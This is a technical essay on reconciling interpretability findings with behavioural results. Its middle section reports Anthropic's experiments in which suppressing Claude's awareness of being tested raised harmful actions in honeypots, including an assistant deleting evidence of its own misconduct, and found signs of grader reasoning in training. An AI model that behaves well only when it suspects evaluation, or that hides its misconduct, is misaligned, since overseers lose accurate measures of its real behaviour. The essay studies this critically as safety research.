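Live runs provide few controlled comparisons. Activation patching works best with two prompts that differ in one respect, but valid and invented actions usually came from different pages, tasks and histories. The researchers tried to create pairs by removing the valid action the agent had chosen and running the agent again. The agent then invented an action only 38% of the time. By the next step, the agent's actions in the original and altered runs matched in only 28% of pairs.

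Attempts to locate the mechanism were also less successful than steering. The best combination of attention and MLP changes corrected only 8.9% of the inventions. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element and could recover it from its action history when the researchers corrupted the list. The same kind of action can thus depend on different parts of the prompt, which an average over many steps would hide.

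Gong and colleagues' approach is a reasonable compromise. They use matched prompts to isolate a direction, then test how much of the effect remains in realistic agent contexts. They could also let the agent continue after the intervention and score the whole run, since a changed tool call may not change the outcome.

### How Anthropic found signs that Claude recognises tests

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in use. Anthropic examined this problem in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, its 2025 report on the model. It had noticed that Sonnet 4.5 rarely did anything harmful in runs where the model wrote that the situation was a test. Discarding those runs would make the evaluation fair only if the model said so every time it suspected a test.

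The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a snapshot from partway through post-training. They checked that its reconstruction error and the number of active features stayed stable on other snapshots, although a feature's meaning can still change between snapshots. They then compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model to see which features had become more active on safety tests.

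The researchers singled out four features, labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". On one set of tests, they measured activations only on the prompts, so the increase could not be a reaction to the model's own remarks about testing. On the other safety tests, they included the replies where possible. The lists of features that increased most also contained features for things such as colons after field names in structured data, so selecting these four involved some judgement.

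The team added six more autoencoder features, with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream". It also made four vectors from pairs of prompts. One pair was "The Assistant is an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and "The Assistant is an AI having a conversation with a user." The researchers subtracted the final-token activations for the second sentence from those for the first to get a vector for testing as opposed to conversation. To inhibit a vector, they steered the network in the opposite direction at every token during a test.

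### What changed when Anthropic suppressed them

The main test used 100 "honeypot" scenarios, which tempt the model to do something harmful for its own benefit. In one, an AI assistant learns that a compliance scan may uncover its misconduct and it could delete the evidence during a maintenance period without leaving a record. Two other tests covered research sabotage and financial crime. The table also gives the rates for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, without steering.

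| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions testing, unsteered | Harmful actions, unsteered | Harmful actions, steered | Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, every vector made the model mention testing less often, but only some increased the rate of harmful actions, in most cases to between 1% and 5%. As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random autoencoder features of the same length as the other autoencoder features. These reduced mentions of testing by less and led to no harmful actions. Anthropic ran each prompt only once, so a vector that produced one or two harmful actions is hard to distinguish from a control, but eight or nine would be unlikely to occur by chance.

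In one honeypot, Sonnet 4.5 originally refused to delete the evidence and did not mention testing. With the testing-versus-conversation vector inhibited, it completed its routine work and then deleted the files. Anthropic takes this as suggestive evidence that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. Anthropic also notes that the steered model deleted the files without written reasoning, which is unusual. Steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or made it reason less well.

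The researchers also tried weaker steering in longer conversations, which another AI model conducted as an auditor using 50 starting instructions. Inhibiting the "fake or suspicious content" feature increased several kinds of concerning behaviour more than the random controls did. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios and did not pursue harmful goals of its own. It did not behave worse in any of these conditions than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 did without steering.

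That comparison is probably conservative, because the older models may also behave better when they recognise a test, and steering them too could well have raised their rates. The evidence therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion that awareness of testing explains some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on these tests.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on the earlier snapshot. Steering increased harmful actions more there than in the final checkpoint, in some cases raising their rate on the honeypots above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that later training also improved the model in ways unrelated to recognising tests. This is plausible, but the same vector may have a weaker effect on the final checkpoint for other reasons, such as a change in how that checkpoint represents tests.

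### The experiment on later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a revised steering method. The researchers used only vectors from contrasting prompts, so the steering didn't depend on an autoencoder trained on another snapshot. By default, they ran all the card's evaluations on the final snapshot, which is the version the public can use.

The researchers also changed the controls, making them from pairs of ordinary sentences, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station." They put the vectors on a common scale and steered about as strongly as they could without producing strange or garbled text. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, the contrastive vectors had varied in length, so the random features were not a matched control for them.

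Inhibiting the testing-versus-conversation vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the automated audits and reduced mentions of testing. The other three test vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. With this vector inhibited, Opus 4.6 behaved worse than unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. This doesn't show that Opus 4.6 is less safe than Opus 4.5, because only Opus 4.6 was steered.

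Another vector, averaged from several pairs of system prompts that also contrasted evaluation with ordinary use, had little effect. If recognising a test were all that mattered, the two vectors should have had similar effects, unless one of them captured that recognition badly. Inhibiting the testing-versus-conversation vector also pushes the network towards having a conversation with a user, which might make it more obliging for reasons unrelated to testing.

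Anthropic gives two interpretations of the increase. Opus 4.6 may assist with misuse more often in realistic conditions than its test results suggest. Alternatively, assessing whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse attempts. It would then do the same in ordinary use, and the unsteered score would better predict its behaviour there.

The system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, reports that inhibiting awareness of testing again moderately increased some undesirable behaviour, including cooperation with misuse and unprompted deception. But one control vector, unrelated to testing, reduced mentions of testing about as much as the vectors meant to inhibit that awareness. A drop in such mentions is therefore weak evidence that steering has removed awareness of being tested.

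For the same card, Anthropic applied a tool that translates activations into written descriptions to samples from training. It found signs of reasoning about a grader in around 5% of the sampled episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. This method studies text from the network's own runs without steering the network, so it doesn't change the function. However, the descriptions may be wrong, and checking them requires interventions that do change it.

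### Whether a steered network is still the same model

Steering changes the function the network computes but leaves the weights file untouched. Adding the same vector to a layer's output at every token position has the same effect as adding a constant term, or bias, to that layer, a change that further training could also make. A score from the steered network therefore may not apply to the original.

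Steering still provides some evidence. If changing a layer's activations along a direction alters the network's behaviour, the computation after that layer is sensitive to that direction. But Anthropic wants to test a stronger claim, about how the unsteered network would behave if it did not recognise the test.

Let R_0 be the unsteered rate of harmful actions on a set of test prompts and R_v the rate with vector v inhibited. Let R* be the rate that the unsteered network would have if the same situations convinced it that they were real. Then

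R_v − R_0 = (R* − R_0) + (R_v − R*)

The first bracketed term is the effect of recognising the test, and the second is the error from using steering as a substitute for a convincing situation. For the strongest vectors on the honeypots, R_0 was 0% and R_v was 8% to 9%. R* could be lower than R_v if steering had harmful side effects, or higher if it suppressed only part of the recognition, so the steered rate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate in real use.

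Random controls can detect damage that any push of that size would cause, but they're much worse at detecting side effects specific to v. Suppose v has a cosine of 0.3 with a direction g that triggers ethical reasoning. Subtracting a vector of length 10 along v then moves the activations 3 units against g. In a residual stream with 4,608 dimensions, like Gemma 2 27B's, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.015 with g, so a random vector of the same length would move the activations about 0.15 units along g. The control could therefore have no effect even if all the harm came from v's overlap with g.

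For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used random features, which are more meaningful than random directions. But it used only ten, and the feature numbers it reports go above one million, so few if any of the ten are likely to have concerned ethics or caution.

Controls also need to match the test vectors in strength and be numerous enough to show the range of accidental effects. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, a random vector prevented 16% of Qwen3-8B's tool calls on one set of requests, but 74% of Qwen3.5-9B's at the same relative strength. The learned vector prevented all of them in both models. Without the control, an experimenter would have attributed the whole effect to the learned direction in both models, although a random vector produced much of it in Qwen3.5-9B.

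Anthropic acknowledges that its vectors might combine awareness of testing with ethical behaviour. It replies that the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct, and that the passages which activate the features don't appear to be about ethics. This reply is fair for the prompt pairs but less convincing for the "fake or suspicious content" feature, which makes words such as "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely. Inhibiting that feature might make the model less likely to identify a scenario as staged, and also less likely to detect wrongdoing within it.

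One of Anthropic's examples counts against this explanation. The auditor gave Sonnet 4.5 user data marked "Do Not Use" and an incentive to train on it. With the feature inhibited, the model used the data and wrote that doing so violated the policy. It could still recognise wrongdoing, although steering may have reduced how much that recognition influenced its decision.

Researchers could test the overlap directly by removing it. If g is a known direction for refusal or ethical concern, scaled to length 1, they can replace v with v − (v · g)g and steer again. An unchanged result would be evidence that g was not responsible. Steering with features for caution or harm would be a stricter control than steering with random features. Neither method is conclusive, because the network may represent ethics along directions that nobody has identified.

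Unsteered runs can support the interpretation. Anthropic sampled ten replies to each of the 100 honeypot prompts and measured the four features from its training comparison. Among replies that did not mention testing, the features predicted which ones would be harmful better than chance, but only weakly. They predicted this even less well when measured on the prompts alone. The researchers used the early snapshot because the final model mentioned testing in too many of its replies, so this evidence comes from a different checkpoint than the main steering results.

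In a long conversation, steering also changes the text that the network later reads. Anthropic saw that conditions with fewer mentions of testing tended to have more concerning behaviour. It suggests that one internal representation may affect both, or that writing "this is a test" may itself restrain the model. Resampling could help to separate these explanations. Researchers could repeatedly remove such sentences from unsteered runs, as Macar and colleagues did with sentences about self-preservation, and see whether the rate of harmful actions rises.

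The best check is to make the scenarios more realistic without steering the network. If unsteered behaviour moved towards the steered rate as realism increased, that would be good evidence that steering had worked as intended. Anthropic also concludes that evaluators need more realistic tests, and expects awareness of testing to matter less in them. Until someone runs this check, the steered rates are better treated as a warning that a good score may depend on recognising the test than as forecasts of behaviour in use.

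### The cost of measuring whole runs

Recording every activation quickly becomes impractical. Gemma 2 27B's residual stream takes up about 424 kilobytes per token across its 46 layers at 16-bit precision. A context of 15,690 tokens, the longest in Gong and colleagues' test, would take up about 6.7 gigabytes, and a thousand such contexts would take up about 6.7 terabytes. Researchers therefore keep activations from a few layers or token positions, or keep only an average. Averages can hide brief signals, and a small sample of tokens can miss them. For this reason, Anthropic warned that its 5% figure for Opus 4.8 might be too low.

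One forward pass over a saved log recovers the activations for every step only if the scaffold never drops or rewrites earlier text. Aghzal and colleagues' web agent received the current page and at most its last three steps, so each action had a new prompt and needs a separate pass.

Steering takes more compute because the network has to generate new text in every condition. Anthropic had 14 test vectors and ten controls for Sonnet 4.5. Running these and an unsteered condition on 100 prompts takes 2,500 runs at one steering strength, without repeats. This may be why the tests on longer conversations used only 50 starting instructions and one strength, but such small samples can miss rare behaviour.

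Only Anthropic can do any of this for Claude. Outsiders can't check the meaning of a feature, try stricter controls or examine the garbled transcripts that the researchers excluded. The steering strength also matters, and Anthropic adjusted it by hand for Sonnet 4.5 to get the largest effect without seriously degrading the text. Outside researchers can use the published prompt pairs to repeat the method on open-weight models, which would test the method but not the claims about Claude.

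## Comparing an internal finding with a behavioural result

Two studies can use the same weights and the same cases and still seem to contradict each other. One may find that a probe recovers the right answer from the activations, while the other finds that the model writes the wrong one. Some researchers conclude that the model "knows" more than it shows, but whether that follows depends on what each study measured.

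### A probe that separates hazards the answers miss

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave 400 patient messages and notes to the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B. Physicians judged that 144 of them contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or an overdose. A program counted a hazard as detected if the model's reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this measure, the model detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%). A probe on the network's activations separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 98.2%. The researchers subtract the first percentage from the second and report the 53-point difference as a gap between what the model knows and what it does.

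AUROC, also called AUC, measures how well the probe ranks the messages and doesn't depend on a cut-off. The 45.1% is a sensitivity, the share of hazards detected at one cut-off, and false alarms don't affect it. A model that answered "call 911" to every message would have a sensitivity of 100%. Subtracting that from the probe's AUROC would give a gap of −1.8 points, although the model's answers would contain no information about who was in danger.

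The probe and the answers can be compared on the same scale in two ways. The first is by accuracy. The probe classified about 96% of the messages correctly and the answers 70% (65 hazards and 216 of the 256 harmless messages), a gap of 26 points. The second is by sensitivity at the same false-alarm rate, which was 15.6% for the answers. If the probe's readings follow a bell curve with the same spread for hazards and harmless messages, an AUROC of 98.2% implies that the probe would catch about 97% of hazards at that rate, about 52 points more than the answers did. This gap is close to the published figure only by coincidence.

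Part of the gap comes from the keyword search. The system prompt said that a care coordinator had shared the message, so a sensible reply might advise the coordinator to "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which wasn't on the keyword list. A refined search raised sensitivity to 72.9%, removing 40 of the 79 apparent misses. Another 21 of the 144 hazards concerned privacy, where good advice might involve neither a doctor nor an ambulance.

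The probe's score may also be inflated. Physicians wrote half of the messages, and the rest were real messages from patients' records. The physician-written half contained 132 of the 144 hazards, while the real half contained 188 of the 256 harmless messages. A classifier that recognised only which half a message came from would catch 92% of hazards and correctly pass 73% of harmless messages. The probe's AUROC was already 96.4% at the earliest layer, where activations averaged over the whole message probably reflect little more than which words it contains. Scoring the probe within the physician-written half, and comparing it with a simple classifier based on word counts, would show how much of its success depends on the network's own processing.

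Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the answers by steering. Their best method added the average difference between the activations for detected and missed hazards. At high strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 misses and turned 4 of the 65 detections into misses. They conclude that current methods can't reliably turn internal knowledge into correct output. But if half of the "misses" were replies with unrecognised wording, the steering direction may partly represent wording, and some of the 79 answers needed no correction.

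### A model that always says yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, avoided having to interpret free text by restricting Qwen3-0.6B to answering "YES" or "NO". They gave it a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe had an AUC of 0.964 on types of argument it had not been trained on.

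The researchers then examined the network's own scores for the two answers. The margin is

m = z_YES − z_NO

and under greedy decoding the model answers YES whenever m is above zero. All 1,200 margins were positive, but the valid conclusions tended to have larger ones, and the margin alone had an AUC of 0.887. For example, if valid conclusions had margins of 3.5 and 3.2 and invalid ones had margins of 2.6 and 2.4, the model would answer YES to all four, yet a cut-off of 3 would separate them perfectly.

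Villuri and colleagues fitted one such cut-off, about 2.93, on 29 of the 30 argument types and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each type. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Ordinary sampling would have revealed little of the ranking, because at a margin of 2.93 and temperature 1 the model outputs NO only about 5% of the time.

Subtracting the margin's score from the probe's makes sense in this study because both use the same measure on the same cases. The probe's advantage was 0.076. In Qwen3-8B, it was only 0.008, so nearly everything the probe could read was also available from the output scores. The larger model answered 84.8% of the questions correctly in free text and 94.3% when the researchers compared only the scores for YES and NO, because 113 of its free-text replies contained neither word.

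The probe's score may overstate how good the small model is at logic. A probe applied to the conclusions without their premises still had an AUC of 0.817, so much of the signal may reflect how plausible a conclusion sounds. The cut-off also has to be refitted when the wording of the question changes. But the study does show that a model with 50% accuracy can still produce a good ranking, and that the output scores may be enough to detect this.

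The same test would help with the triage result. Researchers could end each prompt with a question about whether the message contains a hazard, measure the yes–no margin, and compare its AUROC with the probe's. Basu and colleagues looked for words such as "911" and "emergency" among the network's predictions at the end of the prompt and found them ranked very low. But a free-text reply seldom begins with such a word, so the low rankings are only weak evidence about whether the network would classify the message as hazardous.

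### A wrong count

A third study, Venkatesh's *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), examines two models that miscount repeated words. When asked how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times, separated by spaces, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answers 14 and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answers 8. Probes recovered the correct count almost perfectly from most layers of both models. Venkatesh concludes that the networks represent the count correctly and that a late MLP block overwrites it.

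Venkatesh found the block by applying the network's output step to the residual stream partway through the forward pass, which shows what the network would answer if it stopped there. In the 3B model, the highest-ranked number was 10 just before the MLP in layer 26 and 14 just after it. Separating the words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars instead of spaces reversed the block's effect and gave the correct answer. A researcher who probed comma-separated lists and evaluated space-separated ones would therefore get results that disagreed partly because the inputs differed.

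Venkatesh then replaced the block's output with its average over lists of different words. With this change, the model correctly counted lists of 8, 9 and 11 repeated words, and was off by one for lists of 10, 12 and 15, answering 11, 13 and 14. The block therefore contributes to the error.

The evidence from the 1B model is much weaker. Just before the block that writes 8, the top number was 12 for every list length tested from 8 to 15, so applying the output step there would also have given the wrong count for a list of ten. Setting the block's output to zero never produced a correct answer, and for a list of eight words it changed the model's correct answer to 7.

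The probes could also be detecting the length of the prompt rather than a count of the repeated word. Venkatesh fitted them on 13 prompts containing 3 to 15 repetitions, and the number of repetitions always equalled the length of the list. If the probes still gave the number of repetitions when the lists included varying numbers of other words, that would be good evidence for an internal count.

### Testing the explanations

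A probe's result can disagree with behaviour because the studies don't match, because the readout is faulty, or because the probe detects something the network doesn't use. The disagreement may also reflect a real gap between what the network represents and what it does.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Different weights, inputs or sampling | Run the probe on the evaluation's checkpoint and saved tokens, and sample each case several times | The disagreement shrinks or disappears |
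| Faulty readout | Grade the replies again; compare the scores of the possible answers; fit one cut-off on separate cases | The answers or output scores contain most of what the probe found |
| Probe reads something the network doesn't use | Compare with classifiers that see only the text; remove what the probe reads and rerun the network | The text alone does as well, or the behaviour stays the same although the intervention worked |
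| Real gap | Probe cases the model answers wrongly; change the suspected component | The right answer is present and used in some computation, and a targeted change makes the model give it |

The first two tests are a sensible place to start because they need no causal experiment and often explain much of the gap. More than one explanation can apply. In the triage study, the refined keyword search explained about half of the misses, and the remaining 39 may have other causes.

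People may disagree about whether a bad cut-off is a faulty readout or a real gap. The network itself produced Qwen3-0.6B's large positive margins, and a user would receive wrong answers either way. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a fix. Villuri and colleagues separate a badly placed cut-off, which can be corrected by changing one number, from an answer that can be read with a probe but not ranked by the margin. Only the second problem requires access to the activations.

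*RepProbe* (2026) argues that a model's failure to report the correct number of repeated actions in a video lies in its output pathway. A linear probe read the count from the model's activations more accurately than the model reported it. The model's output step is also linear and receives the same activations, so the paper concludes that the count was available to it. This is reasonable, but the probe had an advantage. It was trained on about 1,000 clips labelled with the correct count, while the output step was trained to predict every kind of text, so the result shows what a readout trained for this task could do.

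Researchers have to intervene on a network to find out whether it uses what a probe reads. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues studied a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder twice, once by how strongly each feature affected the probe and once by how sensitive the model's True–False margin was to it. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features.

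Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. So a probe can depend heavily on features that have little effect on the answer. But removing the features that did affect the answers did not make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from True to False and 4 changed from False to True, whether or not the new answer was correct.

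A failed intervention is harder to interpret. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) required in advance that steering at the answer position be able to change the answer. Steering changed none of 400 answers, so the paper calls the experiment uninterpretable and draws no causal conclusion from it. Basu and colleagues similarly found that steering with features from a sparse autoencoder changed the category of none of 144 hazard cases, and random features changed none either. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change. That is possible, but the intervention may also never have properly reached the network. To rule that out, they would need to show that it altered the later activations or output scores.

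An experiment can also miss an effect when the behaviour is already at its limit. *The Truth Was Never Gone* steered a model along a direction from which a probe could identify the truth perfectly. The model answered truthfully in none of 1,000 cases, with or without steering. This rules out an increase of more than about 0.3 percentage points at the strengths tested, but the test could not have shown a decrease because the rate was already zero. Researchers can avoid this by choosing cases where the model shows the behaviour only some of the time.

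Even a working intervention tests only the direction it changes. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) used two quite different sets of directions to classify medical errors into three types, with almost equal accuracy (51.2% and 51.5%). If steering along one direction fails, the network may still use the information along another. Similarly, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that when a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form the probe can't read.

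The best candidates for a real gap are cases where the model was wrong. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to retrieve a value from earlier in its input and sometimes chose the wrong candidate. On those errors alone, a probe on the final layer recovered the correct value 73.9% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. Cases that the model answered correctly can't account for this result, though they can account for most of a high overall AUC. The result doesn't explain why the network didn't use the value. The counting experiment on Llama-3.2-3B provides some of the missing causal evidence, because changing one block moved the answers close to the correct count.

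### An invented comparison, one change at a time

The following numbers are invented. A shop's chatbot sometimes agrees with customers who are mistaken about its refund policy. One team's probe predicts, from the last token of the input, whether the network will agree. It flags 70% of cases when the input is the bare question. Another team tests the finished chatbot, which agrees in 12% of cases. To find out why the figures differ, they start with the bare question and greedy decoding, then add one part of the deployed system at a time, using 400 new cases for each row.

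| Configuration | Flagged by the probe | Reply agrees with the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Raw question | 70% | 64% |
| Chat template added | 58% | 50% |
| System prompt added | 41% | 33% |
| Sampling added | 40% | 27% |
| Scaffold added | 38% | 12% |

Together, the template and system prompt account for 29 points of the 32-point fall in the probe's figure and 31 points of the 52-point fall in the behavioural rate. Much of the original contrast between 70% and 12% is therefore due to a difference in inputs.

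The drop from 33% to 27% when the team adds sampling could be chance. The standard error of the difference between two independent rates is

√( 0.33 × 0.67 / 400 + 0.27 × 0.73 / 400 ) ≈ 0.032

so a drop of 6 points is about 1.9 standard errors, just under the usual threshold of two. The team would need about 910 cases per row for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. Alternatively, they could use the same 400 cases in both rows. If 24 replies changed from agreeing to disagreeing and none changed the other way, the drop would still be 6 points, but it would be about 4.9 standard errors from zero.

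The probe's change from 41% to 40% must come from using different cases. Sampling can't explain it, because the probe reads only the input.

The scaffold checks each draft against the refund policy and replaces drafts that contradict it. The drop from 27% to 12% is more than five standard errors, so the scaffold clearly affects behaviour, while the probe's change of 2 points is well within chance. The probe measures the network's first draft, before the scaffold checks it. Steering the network to disagree more often might improve the drafts, but the shop can't use the probe's reading to work out how often customers receive a wrong answer.

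A statement about how much the scaffold contributes has to name the configuration to which it was added. The scaffold was added last, when 27% of the drafts were wrong. It corrected 15 of every 27 wrong drafts, or 56%, which reduced the error rate by 15 points. If it corrected the same share of wrong answers to raw questions, adding it first would reduce the rate from 64% to about 28%, a drop of 36 points. The other three changes would then account for only 16 points instead of 37.

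One extra row, with the scaffold added to the raw question, would show whether the scaffold corrects a constant share. Testing every combination of the four changes would take 16 rows and 6,400 cases, which is worthwhile only if the team needs to know how the changes interact. The team needs only the last two rows to decide whether to keep the scaffold in the finished chatbot.

### When the two results agree

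In the first row of the invented table, the probe flags 70% of cases and the model agrees with the mistake in 64%. These similar rates could come from largely different cases. The probe and the behaviour could match in anywhere from 34% to 94% of cases, depending on how much they overlap. If the two results were independent, they would match in about 56%. The teams therefore need both results for every case, as well as the averages.

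Moving the probe's cut-off can also easily produce similar rates. A higher cut-off would make the probe flag exactly 12% of cases in the last row, but the probe would still read activations from before the scaffold's check. A match produced this way is not evidence that the probe explains the behaviour.

Even when an internal finding matches a behavioural result case by case, the match can come from something visible in the text. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions and used probes to predict which were correct. In the 4B model, the probes had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.84, while a baseline using ten features of the written answer, including its length and format, scored 0.95 to 0.97. Wrong answers were often fragments, which were recognisable without looking inside the network. When the researchers labelled answers as correct by matching keywords, the labels depended on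 the wording, so a probe could appear to detect correctness by detecting the same wording.

Text baselines are as important when a probe agrees with behaviour as when it doesn't. A comparison with an untrained network is also useful. *FactoryBench* (2026) applied probes to a model that had read sensor data from industrial robots. The probe for fault type did no better on the trained network than on an untrained one, so its modest success was no evidence that the model had learned to recognise fault types.

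Another check is to leave out a whole category of cases during training. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes to detect errors that the researchers inserted into a model's context. The inserted values differed from the originals in their digits, units and size, so a probe could have learned those differences. The paper therefore also tested each probe on a type of error missing from its training set. Success on new types is better evidence than success on new examples of the same types, although all the types may still share some cue.

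### Standards for internal claims

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability could show things about a model that benchmarks miss, such as a correct answer reached by a bad shortcut. They say this requires claims that are falsifiable (some test could prove them wrong), reproducible (they hold in repeated runs and under moderate changes to the inputs) and predictive (they predict what the model will do in new conditions).

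They illustrate the need for prediction with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". Suppose that in the data used to study the model, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could then represent "doctor" or "male". Both readings fit the data, but only the first suggests that the model infers a person's sex from their profession. Sentences about female doctors and male nurses would distinguish the two readings, because they predict different activations.

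Venkatesh's account of counting does make such a prediction. If the block responds to words separated by spaces, any other separator should stop it producing the wrong answer. This held in Llama-3.2-3B, but no separator restored the correct answer in Llama-3.2-1B or Qwen2.5-1.5B. The claim is therefore well supported for the 3B model but needs to be weakened for the other two.

Villuri and colleagues predicted that worked examples would help the small model mainly by moving its margins closer to zero. Four examples moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above the cut-off to 0.01 and mostly kept the cases in the same order. Accuracy rose to about 82%, almost the same as with the fitted cut-off. This is good evidence for their explanation, because the margins could have stayed where they were or changed order.

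Lee and colleagues compare four families of methods against the three standards and find that none clearly meets all of them. They rate sparse autoencoders as not reproducible, partly because the features depend on the training data. They rate probing as reproducible, but only possibly falsifiable and predictive. The reproducibility rating for probing seems generous, because Laubrock and Tsatsos found that some probes lost accuracy or needed new cut-offs on another checkpoint. Reproducibility therefore depends on the claim as well as the method.

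Barez and colleagues note that researchers judge sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations, and steering vectors by how much they change behaviour, which makes the methods hard to compare. They propose testing methods jointly on five dimensions, including stability and causal validity, and complain that many papers lack simple baselines. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for researchers to share guidelines and publish results in a form that other people's software can recheck.

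In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) recommends defining a causal result as an average over a stated set of inputs and a stated set of interventions. The counting study shows why the interventions need to be stated. "Removing the block" in Llama-3.2-3B could mean replacing its output with its average output or setting its output to zero. Using the average gave the correct count for three of the six list lengths, but using zero gave the correct count for only one.

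These standards would make internal claims easier to test, but a claim that meets them may still concern inputs unlike those in the behavioural study.

### A form for recording both studies

Behavioural results have a similar reporting problem. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) says that results for complete systems depend heavily on context and are hard to compare, and that shared reporting standards are still needed. The Harness Card proposed by Zhang, Xu and colleagues would cover the scaffold, but an internal study also needs to record the inputs, the layer and the measurement.

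A short form with the two studies side by side is enough to find most mismatches. Here it is filled in for the triage study:

| Item | Behavioural result | Internal finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Replies catch 45.1% of hazards | Activations separate hazardous from harmless messages |
| Weights and precision | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, 16-bit | Same |
| Cases | 400 messages, half written by physicians and half real | Same |
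| Input format | Triage system prompt and message | Same |
| Sampling | Temperature 1, one reply per case, up to 300 tokens | None; the probe reads the input |
| Scaffold | None | None |
| Measurement | Search for phrases advising urgent care | Logistic regression on layer 23, averaged over input tokens |
| Result | Sensitivity 45.1%, specificity 84.4% | AUROC 98.2%, accuracy about 96% |
| Known weakness | Refined search raises sensitivity to 72.9% | AUROC is already 96.4% at the earliest layer |
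| Intervention | Not applicable | Best steering vector corrected 19 of 79 misses and spoiled 4 of 65 detections |
| Evidence against the claim would be | Physicians find suitable advice in most of the missed cases | A text-only classifier does as well within the physician-written half |

The two columns match on weights, cases and input format, so the probe results and the replies can be compared. The most useful next steps are to have physicians grade the replies and to test the probe against a text-only classifier. Both would take fewer resources than another steering experiment. Sampling several replies per message would also help, because at temperature 1 a borderline case can be a detection in one reply and a miss in another. Even a weak random steering vector changed seven misses to detections and seven detections to misses.

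For a tool-using agent, the form would also need to list the context limit, the tools and the point in the run at which the researchers recorded activations. For every kind of system, the researchers should keep a file with one row per run, containing the exact input tokens, the reply, the score and the internal reading. Someone else can then apply a different grader or cut-off without running the network again.
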